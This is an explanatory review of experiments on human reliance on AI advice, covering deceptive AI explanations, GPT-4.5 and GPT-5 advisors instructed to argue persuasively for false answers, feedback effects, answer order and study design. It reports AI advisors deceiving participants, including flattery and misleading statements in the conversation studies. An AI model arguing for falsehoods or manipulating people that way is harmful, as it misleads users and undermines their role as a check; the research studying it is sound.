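*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that false answers were harder to reject when they came with explanations, though the explanations should have made them easier to reject if people checked them. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's judgement, which was wrong half the time, and could revise their own. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

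A wrong label raised the final belief rating for false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels did. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, although they may have overrated their knowledge.

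Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This comparison is less convincing because it measures how far people moved in either direction. If people already leaned towards the truth, they had much more room to move towards a deceptive explanation than towards an honest one, which mostly confirmed their first rating. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being more persuasive.

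The participants seem to have checked, to some extent, whether the AI's reasons supported its judgement. One explanation defended a headline about plans by the television network Newsmax to expand by saying that it had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a network with no plans to grow. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation had a gap of this kind. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Noticing such gaps is of little use against an explanation that is logically valid but factually false.

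### Conversations with an AI that has a side to argue

In a conversation, people can also check an answer by asking about the part they doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The questions were hard, and the students' first answers were right about half the time.

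The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, even a false one. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer. The researchers told students that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it had been told which answer to defend.

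In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They felt very unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%. On that question, 95% switched if the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the right answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the advisor's record made almost no difference.

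Some of these students might have switched without an advisor. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the student's confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. At 21% confidence it is about 40%. The switch rates were far above that, but the switches didn't help. In the first experiment, the advisor was right on the last question for half of the students. It won over 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, and their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

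### Feedback about the advisor

The third experiment made it much harder for the AI to change students' answers. The last question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong option, so any switch was harmful. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation with the AI or see only a one-line hint stating its answer.

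| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The abstract describes the 67% and 21% as how often people learned to trust helpful and unhelpful models. A reader could easily take the 67% as uptake of correct advice, but it is the share of students who gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain of, because an advisor with a perfect record argued against it. Feedback protected students from the advisor that had always been wrong and exposed them to the one that had always been right. Averaged over the two advisors, 44% of students gave up their correct answer with feedback and 43% without it. (Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

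The students who gave way to the reliable advisor were not being foolish. Suppose someone starts with no idea how accurate an advisor is, so that every accuracy from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After n answers, of which k were right, the chance that the next one will be right is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After four right answers out of four, the advisor's estimated chance of being right is 5/6, or 83%. After four wrong ones, it is 1/6, or 17%. Only 55% of the first answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were right. If the errors are unrelated, an advisor with an 83% chance of being right will be right in about 80% of its conflicts with such answers, and one with a 17% chance will be right in about 14%. Switching was therefore likely to help after four right answers and to harm after four wrong ones. It harmed the students with the reliable advisor only because the researchers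 had chosen a question that those students had answered correctly.

This kind of feedback helps people learn how often to follow an advisor, which can be very useful, but it doesn't show them which of a good advisor's answers are wrong.

Students also seem to have started with a high opinion of the AI and lowered it when they saw errors. In the first experiment, the unhelpful advisor persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The helpful advisor's rate rose from 80% to 95%, but it had much less room to rise. The researchers offered no reward for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have been harder to persuade or quicker to learn.

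### When the truth had an advantage

Conversation made the AI more persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of the students who discussed the last question with the AI gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a hint. But the earlier questions, on which students felt confident whether or not they were correct, suggest that conversation also helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice. Among students without feedback who disagreed with the AI, those who had a conversation took up correct advice 81% of the time and wrong advice 48% of the time. With hints, the rates were 25% and 32%. Discrimination was therefore 33 points after a conversation and slightly negative after a hint.

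In this experiment, each student's advisor was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so its record could have affected the results. The advisor's record made no difference to students without feedback on the last question, which makes this less likely. However, in the first conversation, before any advisor had a record, the two rates were only 65% and 59%, and it isn't clear why the gap grew later.

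Jones and colleagues then combined 677 conflicts, drawn from all four experiments, in which the AI's record could not explain such a difference. They estimated both kinds of uptake at different levels of confidence in the first answer.

| Confidence in first answer | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

If people acted only on how sure they felt, the two rates would be equal. They are nearly equal at 50% confidence but 17 points apart at 90%, where people were more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one. People who are confidently right may know something that contradicts the AI's argument, while people who are unsure have little to test it against. This limits the benefit of confidence, because people usually consult an AI about things they are unsure of.

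Some false answers were also hard to defend. One question asked on what day a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the AI was instructed to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across the four experiments, the AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Excluding these concessions slightly weakened the overall advantage of true answers, which fell just short of statistical significance, but strengthened the advantage among confident people.

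The AI may also argue better for answers it would have given anyway. GPT-4.5 could usually answer these questions correctly, so without instructions it would normally have given the true answer. A model that has learned a falsehood might argue for it just as well as these models argued for the truth.

Other features of the conversations that were linked to persuasion had little to do with accuracy. Students were more likely to switch if the AI had flattered them or made misleading statements, but not if it had used mathematics. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the AI may have flattered students partly because they were already changing their minds.

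### Human advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited people online and had some of them do the AI's job. These human advisors also had to argue for an assigned answer, whatever they believed themselves. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, about 71% of people switched to the AI's answer and 48% to the human advisor's. (The abstract's figures of 83% and 65% include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the person's first answer.)

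A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors. The AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for the human advisors. The human advisors often had no good explanation, even for correct answers. When they argued for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. People may give an advisor less credit for being right if the reasons sound wrong.

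| Advisor | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 32 |

These rates imply that people ended up right on about 66% of the last questions after talking to a person and 58% after talking to the AI, up from 50% at the start. The human advisors were less persuasive but more useful, because people were much better at resisting their wrong answers. The difference in how well people told right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the human advisors, because both kinds of advisor were wrong equally often. In ordinary use, GPT-5 would have answered far more of these questions correctly than the human advisors, and people would have gained from following it.

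Human advisors were least convincing when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected. They persuaded 26% of people in that case, compared with 43% when they had initially chosen the false answer themselves. People may find it hard to argue well for something they don't believe. GPT-5 did not show this difficulty, at least on these questions, and never conceded in 702 conversations.

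### Learning from feedback

People don't always act on what they notice about an advisor. In the second experiment, where students received no feedback, those with the unhelpful AI rated it as wrong more often (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than those with the helpful AI did (3.0), but they followed its advice just as often. Even in the first experiment, 61% of the students who had seen the unhelpful AI fail four times took its advice on a fifth question they were unsure about, although the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards. People may follow an AI they distrust if they trust their own answer even less.

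*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes several ways feedback can fail. Feedback may leave people's beliefs about the AI unchanged, change them too little, or change them without affecting how much people rely on the AI. Each failure needs a different remedy. A running summary of the AI's results might help people who haven't noticed its errors, but it would do little for those who know about the errors and follow the advice anyway.

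Feedback could help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones if it taught them to use a cue that varies from one answer to the next. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested this using an AI's reported confidence in each answer. Participants saw only the confidence, predicted whether the AI's answer was right, and immediately learned whether their prediction was correct. For some participants the AI was overconfident, for others underconfident, and for a third group its confidence was reversed, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. All three groups got better at telling right answers from wrong ones with practice.

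The dermatologists in the melanoma experiment had a cue of this kind on their screens and made little use of it, but they had no feedback to help them learn how useful it was. The participants in *Learning to Trust* had an easier task because they had no answer of their own to give up and only the AI's confidence to consider.

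## How much the results depend on the design of the study

Studies that find people stubborn often have very different designs from studies that find them gullible. Some showed people the AI's answer seconds after they had given their own, while others waited months. The AI was nearly always right in some studies, but in others the researchers picked cases so that it was wrong half the time. These choices can turn a gain in accuracy into a loss even if people respond to advice in the same way.

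### Changes that have nothing to do with the advice

People who answer the same question twice sometimes change their answer without learning anything new. In Yi and colleagues' ear study, participants changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones, and 33 of those correct answers had matched the AI's. That is about 4% of the roughly 790 correct answers they shared with the AI at the start. In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, including 11 of the 640 (1.7%) that had matched the AI's. They also corrected 5 of the 84 errors they shared with the AI (6%). Roser and colleagues list these corrections as a possible benefit of the AI, but watching the video again could explain both the 5 corrections and the 11 changes to wrong answers.

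Changes that people make only because they take a second look are easy to spot when the AI agrees with the first answer, but in a conflict, researchers count a corrected slip as uptake of correct advice. If the endoscopists had changed their answers as often in conflicts as they did when the AI agreed with them, they would have corrected 6% of their errors and lost 1.7% of their correct answers without any help. That difference of about 4 points is more than half of the 7-point gap between their uptake of correct and wrong advice. The 6% is based on only five corrections, too few for a reliable estimate, but a second look could produce much of a gap this small.

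The time between the two answers probably matters too. In the ear study, the AI's help always came in the second session, so anything participants had learned in the three months before it counted as a benefit of the AI. Yi and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the order. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, left almost no gap. They asked veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eight of the radiologists gave provisional answers, clicked a button to see the AI's and could then revise their own. They made only 70 changes in 10,560 answers, and 65 of those were in conflict cases. That leaves 5 changes among roughly 9,000 answers on which the AI agreed with them. (Most of those answers concerned findings that were plainly absent, which gave the radiologists little to reconsider.)

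People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI's answer matched, even when the gap between their first and second answers is short. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked people to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. One group answered, saw a program's estimate of the risk and answered again, usually within seconds. They changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but the share that matched the program's rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. These figures imply that about 7.0% of their predictions changed to match the program's and 3.3% changed to differ from it. They therefore switched in about 18% of conflicts and abandoned about 5% of the answers that had matched the program's.

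Some participants who changed their answer when the program was recorded as agreeing with them may still have been reacting to it. The program displayed only a probability, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest. Participants often used a lower threshold, and predicted re-arrest in a quarter of the cases in which they themselves put the risk below 50%. Someone who had predicted no re-arrest might have taken a displayed risk of 45% as a warning and changed their answer, even though the researchers had counted it as agreement.

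### A control group that also answers twice

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of a second look, some people have to answer twice without seeing any advice. Let r₀ be the share of wrong first answers that they correct on questions where the AI would have been right. Let w₀ be the share of correct first answers that they lose on questions where it would have been wrong. With r and w as the uptake rates of people who do see the advice,

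discrimination due to the advice = (r − w) − (r₀ − w₀)

The two groups need to answer the same questions, because people waver more on hard ones.

Few studies have a control group of people who can change their answers without seeing the AI's. Salomons and colleagues included one in their card game with robots. Its switch rate was 6%, compared with 29% for people who saw the robots' choices, which suggests that about a fifth of the apparent conformity was ordinary reconsideration.

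*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) reports an experiment on false news that included a control. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true, then judged each one again. Before their second answer, they only reviewed the text for five of the items, and for the other 20 they saw a program's verdict, usually with some form of explanation. The items rotated between these conditions, so every item appeared both with and without AI advice. This makes it possible to calculate r₀ and w₀ for the same items, although each person contributes only five unaided pairs of answers.

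AI advice did not improve overall accuracy in this experiment. This is unsurprising, because Yao chose the 25 items so that the program was wrong on 10 of them. When the program was wrong, about 61% of final answers matched its verdict, whether people saw only the verdict or also the words that had influenced it. That 61% includes people who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

### Answering first or seeing the AI first

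Many researchers expect people to resist an AI's errors better if they commit to their own answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to confirm this strongly. The study gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, with help from an invented AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half gave their own judgement and then confirmed or modified the AI's. The other half did these steps in the opposite order.

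In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's answer first. *Judge first, then ask*, an online lesson for people who use AI at work, cites this result as evidence for writing down one's own answer before asking an AI. But the 66% figure is for verdicts given before people saw the AI's answer, so the comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, not that answering first protects anyone from it. The same problem affects the two cases in which the AI was right, where 63% of the people who saw the AI's answer first got both right, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it.

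It is fairer to compare the answers both groups gave after seeing the wrong advice. Of the people who had judged first, 43% were right, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had judged first went from 49 correct answers to 32, so they lost at least a third of the correct answers they had started with. Of these 74 people, only 10 accepted the AI's verdict. Another 32 chose "medium", which the experiment also counted as an error. A study that recorded only full switches to the AI's answer would have missed them.

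When Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong, the difference almost disappeared. The next table compares the two orders in three settings.

| What the figure describes | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases, 150 people: right when the AI was wrong | 43% | 34% |
| Criminal cases, 260 people: right on all three cases where the AI was wrong | 31% | 30% |
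| X-rays of dogs: right when the AI was wrong | 66% | 62% |
| X-rays of dogs: right when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Predictions of re-arrest: right overall | 57.6% | 57.4% |

The X-ray figures cover only the findings on which the researchers expected specialists to agree most, because specialists' majority vote was the answer key. Answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and cost 2 points when it was right. If G is that gain, L is that loss and a is the AI's accuracy, the overall effect of answering first is

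(1 − a)G − aL

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer did 4 points better than the other group when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. With those differences, answering first helps overall only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so answering first would lower the overall result by about 1.6 points. Both differences could be due to chance, since the groups had only 8 and 11 radiologists, but the same calculation can be used for any task.

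The X-ray study gives better evidence that people defer less to the AI when they answer first. A red triangle appeared beside any finding the AI scored at 60% or more. Findings just above and just below 60% should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump at that score in how often radiologists reported them must come mostly from the triangle. The jump was 24 points for radiologists who saw the AI from the start and 11 points for those who had answered first. Answering first hardly changed accuracy, because people who defer less follow less of the good advice as well as less of the bad.

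Another drawback of answering first was that these radiologists were less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

In the re-arrest experiment, which had 531 participants, answering before seeing the program's prediction made no difference to accuracy or to how often people's yes-or-no predictions matched the program's. But people who answered first ended up with risk estimates closer to the program's, 13.3 points away on average compared with 16.1 for those who saw its prediction from the start. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down an estimate may have made people more aware of the program's influence. Perhaps people also moved closer to the program's estimate because they could see how far theirs was from it.

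These experiments give little reason to think that the main disagreement between researchers comes from whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Asking for a first answer may make people somewhat more resistant to the AI's, but the effect is small in most of the experiments and reversed in one.

### How often the AI is wrong

Experimenters often choose cases so that the AI is wrong on 30% to 50% of them, because they need wrong advice to measure how often people follow it. Suppose people who were right switch to the AI's wrong answer about 40% of the time, and a researcher wants to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. That takes about 90 cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. If people are right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the study needs about 280 answers when the AI is 50% accurate and about 2,800 when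 it is 95% accurate.

A study in which the AI is often wrong is useful for measuring how people respond to errors, but it is a poor measure of whether the AI helps them. The next table applies the dermatologists' uptake rates, 46% for correct advice and 39% for wrong advice, to AIs of different accuracy. It assumes that people are right 65% of the time on their own and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

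| AI's accuracy | Beneficial revisions (share of all cases) | Harmful revisions (share of all cases) | Change in accuracy (points) | Switches that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1% | 12.7% | −4.6 | 39% |
| 70% | 11.3% | 7.6% | +3.7 | 60% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 2.5% | +12.0 | 85% |
| 95% | 15.3% | 1.3% | +14.0 | 92% |

People in the first and last rows respond to right and wrong advice in exactly the same way, but in the first row most of their switches do harm. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 61%. A researcher who sets the AI's accuracy at 50% will find that people accept too much advice. One who sets it at 90% will find that they accept too little, since copying that AI every time would add 25 points.

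Real people may not keep switching answers at the same rates when the AI's accuracy changes. If they learn how accurate the AI is, they will probably follow a poor one less and a good one more, as the students with feedback did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. So it is unfair to mislead participants about the AI and then blame them for trusting it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, raises this objection to an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and showed them 15 examples consistent with that figure, then tested them on cases where it was right only about 60% of the time.

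People on their own were about as accurate as the weakened AI, so the AI was right in roughly half of the conflicts. If the AI had really been 85% accurate, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would have been right in nearly four out of five. Following the AI's advice was reasonable given what participants had read and seen. Collins also points out that whenever a change to the procedure made people follow less of the wrong advice, they also followed less of the correct advice, and accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment still measures how people respond to an AI that is less accurate than they believe, as can happen when a program is used in a new hospital or on a new kind of case.

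### Planted errors and stronger models

The results depend on the kind of errors the AI makes as well as the number. Rastogi's team created some of the AI's errors by reversing its predictions, and Agudo and colleagues made the AI's errors contradict every witness. People may catch errors like these more easily than an AI's own mistakes, which tend to occur on cases that are hard for everyone. Shaw and Nave did the reverse by having the chatbot give the wrong answers that people find most tempting. Neither kind of experiment gives a good estimate of how often people will accept the errors an AI makes by itself.

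Many recent experiments also used weak or ageing AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba used decision trees, Yao used a small program trained to recognise fake news, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 models in their conversations. AI accuracy can change a great deal between an experiment and its publication, or soon after. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search made about half as many errors as GPT-4o on Agarwal and colleagues' true-or-false statements.

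Harmful revisions become rarer as models improve, because there is less wrong advice to follow. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, since the obvious ones disappear first and a stronger model can give better arguments for a wrong answer. This is a plausible guess that the experiments with older models can't test, but its effect on the total would be limited. If people were initially right in 65% of cases and accepted every wrong answer from a 95% accurate AI, harmful revisions would occur in about 3% of all cases (5% × 65%). That is less than half of the 7.6% for the 70% accurate AI in the table, even though people resist most of that AI's errors.

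The share of wrong AI answers that people adopt could rise towards 100% while the number of harmful revisions falls. That would be an improvement if the aim is more correct answers, but a failure if people are meant to act as a check on the AI.

### Higher stakes

Most experiments pay people a few dollars for judgements that affect nobody. In the re-arrest experiment, participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 and spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed a check on whether they were reading it. The 531 who remained were therefore more attentive than the average volunteer, but hardly comparable to a judge deciding a real case.

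The veterinary radiologists did their normal task, though with old X-rays, and they seem to have taken more care when a mistake would have been serious. When the AI flagged a finding that needed no urgent treatment, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, so it needs another test.

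Records from real workplaces rarely include the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. They report that officials depart from its rating in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials' 97% agreement rate isn't directly comparable with the 17% of participants in the first experiment who accepted the invented AI's wrong verdict, because it covers all ratings, including the correct ones, and nobody recorded what the officials would have decided alone. The 18% isn't the system's overall accuracy, since it leaves out everyone with a lower rating. Changing a rating also takes more effort than accepting it, because a second person has to approve the change.

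### Tumour boards

In hospitals, specialists meet as tumour boards to choose treatments for cancer patients. Their decisions have far higher stakes than a quiz question, but often there is no agreed right answer. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 papers on AI and tumour boards, 14 of which gave agreement rates for ordinary boards. They reported 62% to 76% agreement between AI and board. The top figure, 76.4% before rounding, is doubtful because it comes from a study of 100 patients, which could only give a whole percentage. They also reported that study's agreement corrected for chance as 0.764, so somebody probably wrote the corrected figure as a percentage.

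Agreement depends heavily on how many options a study distinguishes. For 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, ChatGPT and the tumor board agreed on 70.4% of cases when there were three options and on 91.1% when the only question was whether to give chemotherapy after surgery. When they disagreed, ChatGPT usually recommended more treatment. They agreed less often about patients who were 70 or older or in poor general health.

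These agreement rates don't measure how often people changed their minds, and even a count of those changes wouldn't show whether they helped or harmed. If a board disagreed with an AI about 40 patients and changed its recommendation for 20 of them, all 20 changes might have helped or all 20 might have harmed.

The board's original decision can't be treated as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that boards differ from one another, and that some overruled an AI for good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes, that were not in the information it had. A judge who departs from a risk score may likewise be weighing the seriousness of the crime, which the score does not measure. In the Pennsylvania data, 68% of people convicted of drug felonies went to prison, compared with 21% of those convicted of lesser drug offences, although the two groups were about equally likely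 to be arrested again.

### A study that could settle the main disputes

A better experiment would use professionals and a task with a reliable answer key, such as diagnosing skin lesions that have biopsy results. Each person would record a first answer and their confidence in it. A computer would then randomly choose whether they saw the AI's answer or only looked at the case again. A third group would instead see the AI's answer from the start. The same cases would rotate through all three groups, with the same time between the first and second looks.

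The AI would make its own errors at its usual rate, so that participants' experience of it matched ordinary use. This would take a large study. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and people are right 65% of the time. To measure the gap between uptake of correct and wrong advice with a standard error of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 12,000 answers from people who answered before seeing the advice, such as 125 people judging 100 cases each. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same person or about the same case tend to be similar. The cases would also have to include a few hundred different AI errors, compared with five in the ear study.

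With these data, researchers could test whether people can tell when the AI is right, by comparing the gap between r and w with the gap between r₀ and w₀. They could also compare final accuracy with that of the people who took a second look without advice, which is a fairer test of the AI's benefit than a comparison with first answers. They could work out whether people would have been more accurate if they had switched more or less often, which would show whether a given group was, on average, too stubborn or too compliant with a given AI. Repeating the study with a weaker and a stronger model on the same cases would show whether the stronger model's errors are harder to catch.

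Studies of treatment decisions need a different design, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees how the alternative would have worked. Researchers could randomly assign tumour board meetings to work with or without an AI and compare patients' survival, side effects and quality of life. This would show whether access to the AI helped patients, but not which changes of mind were right. Survival data can take years to collect, and by then the hospital would probably be using a different model.
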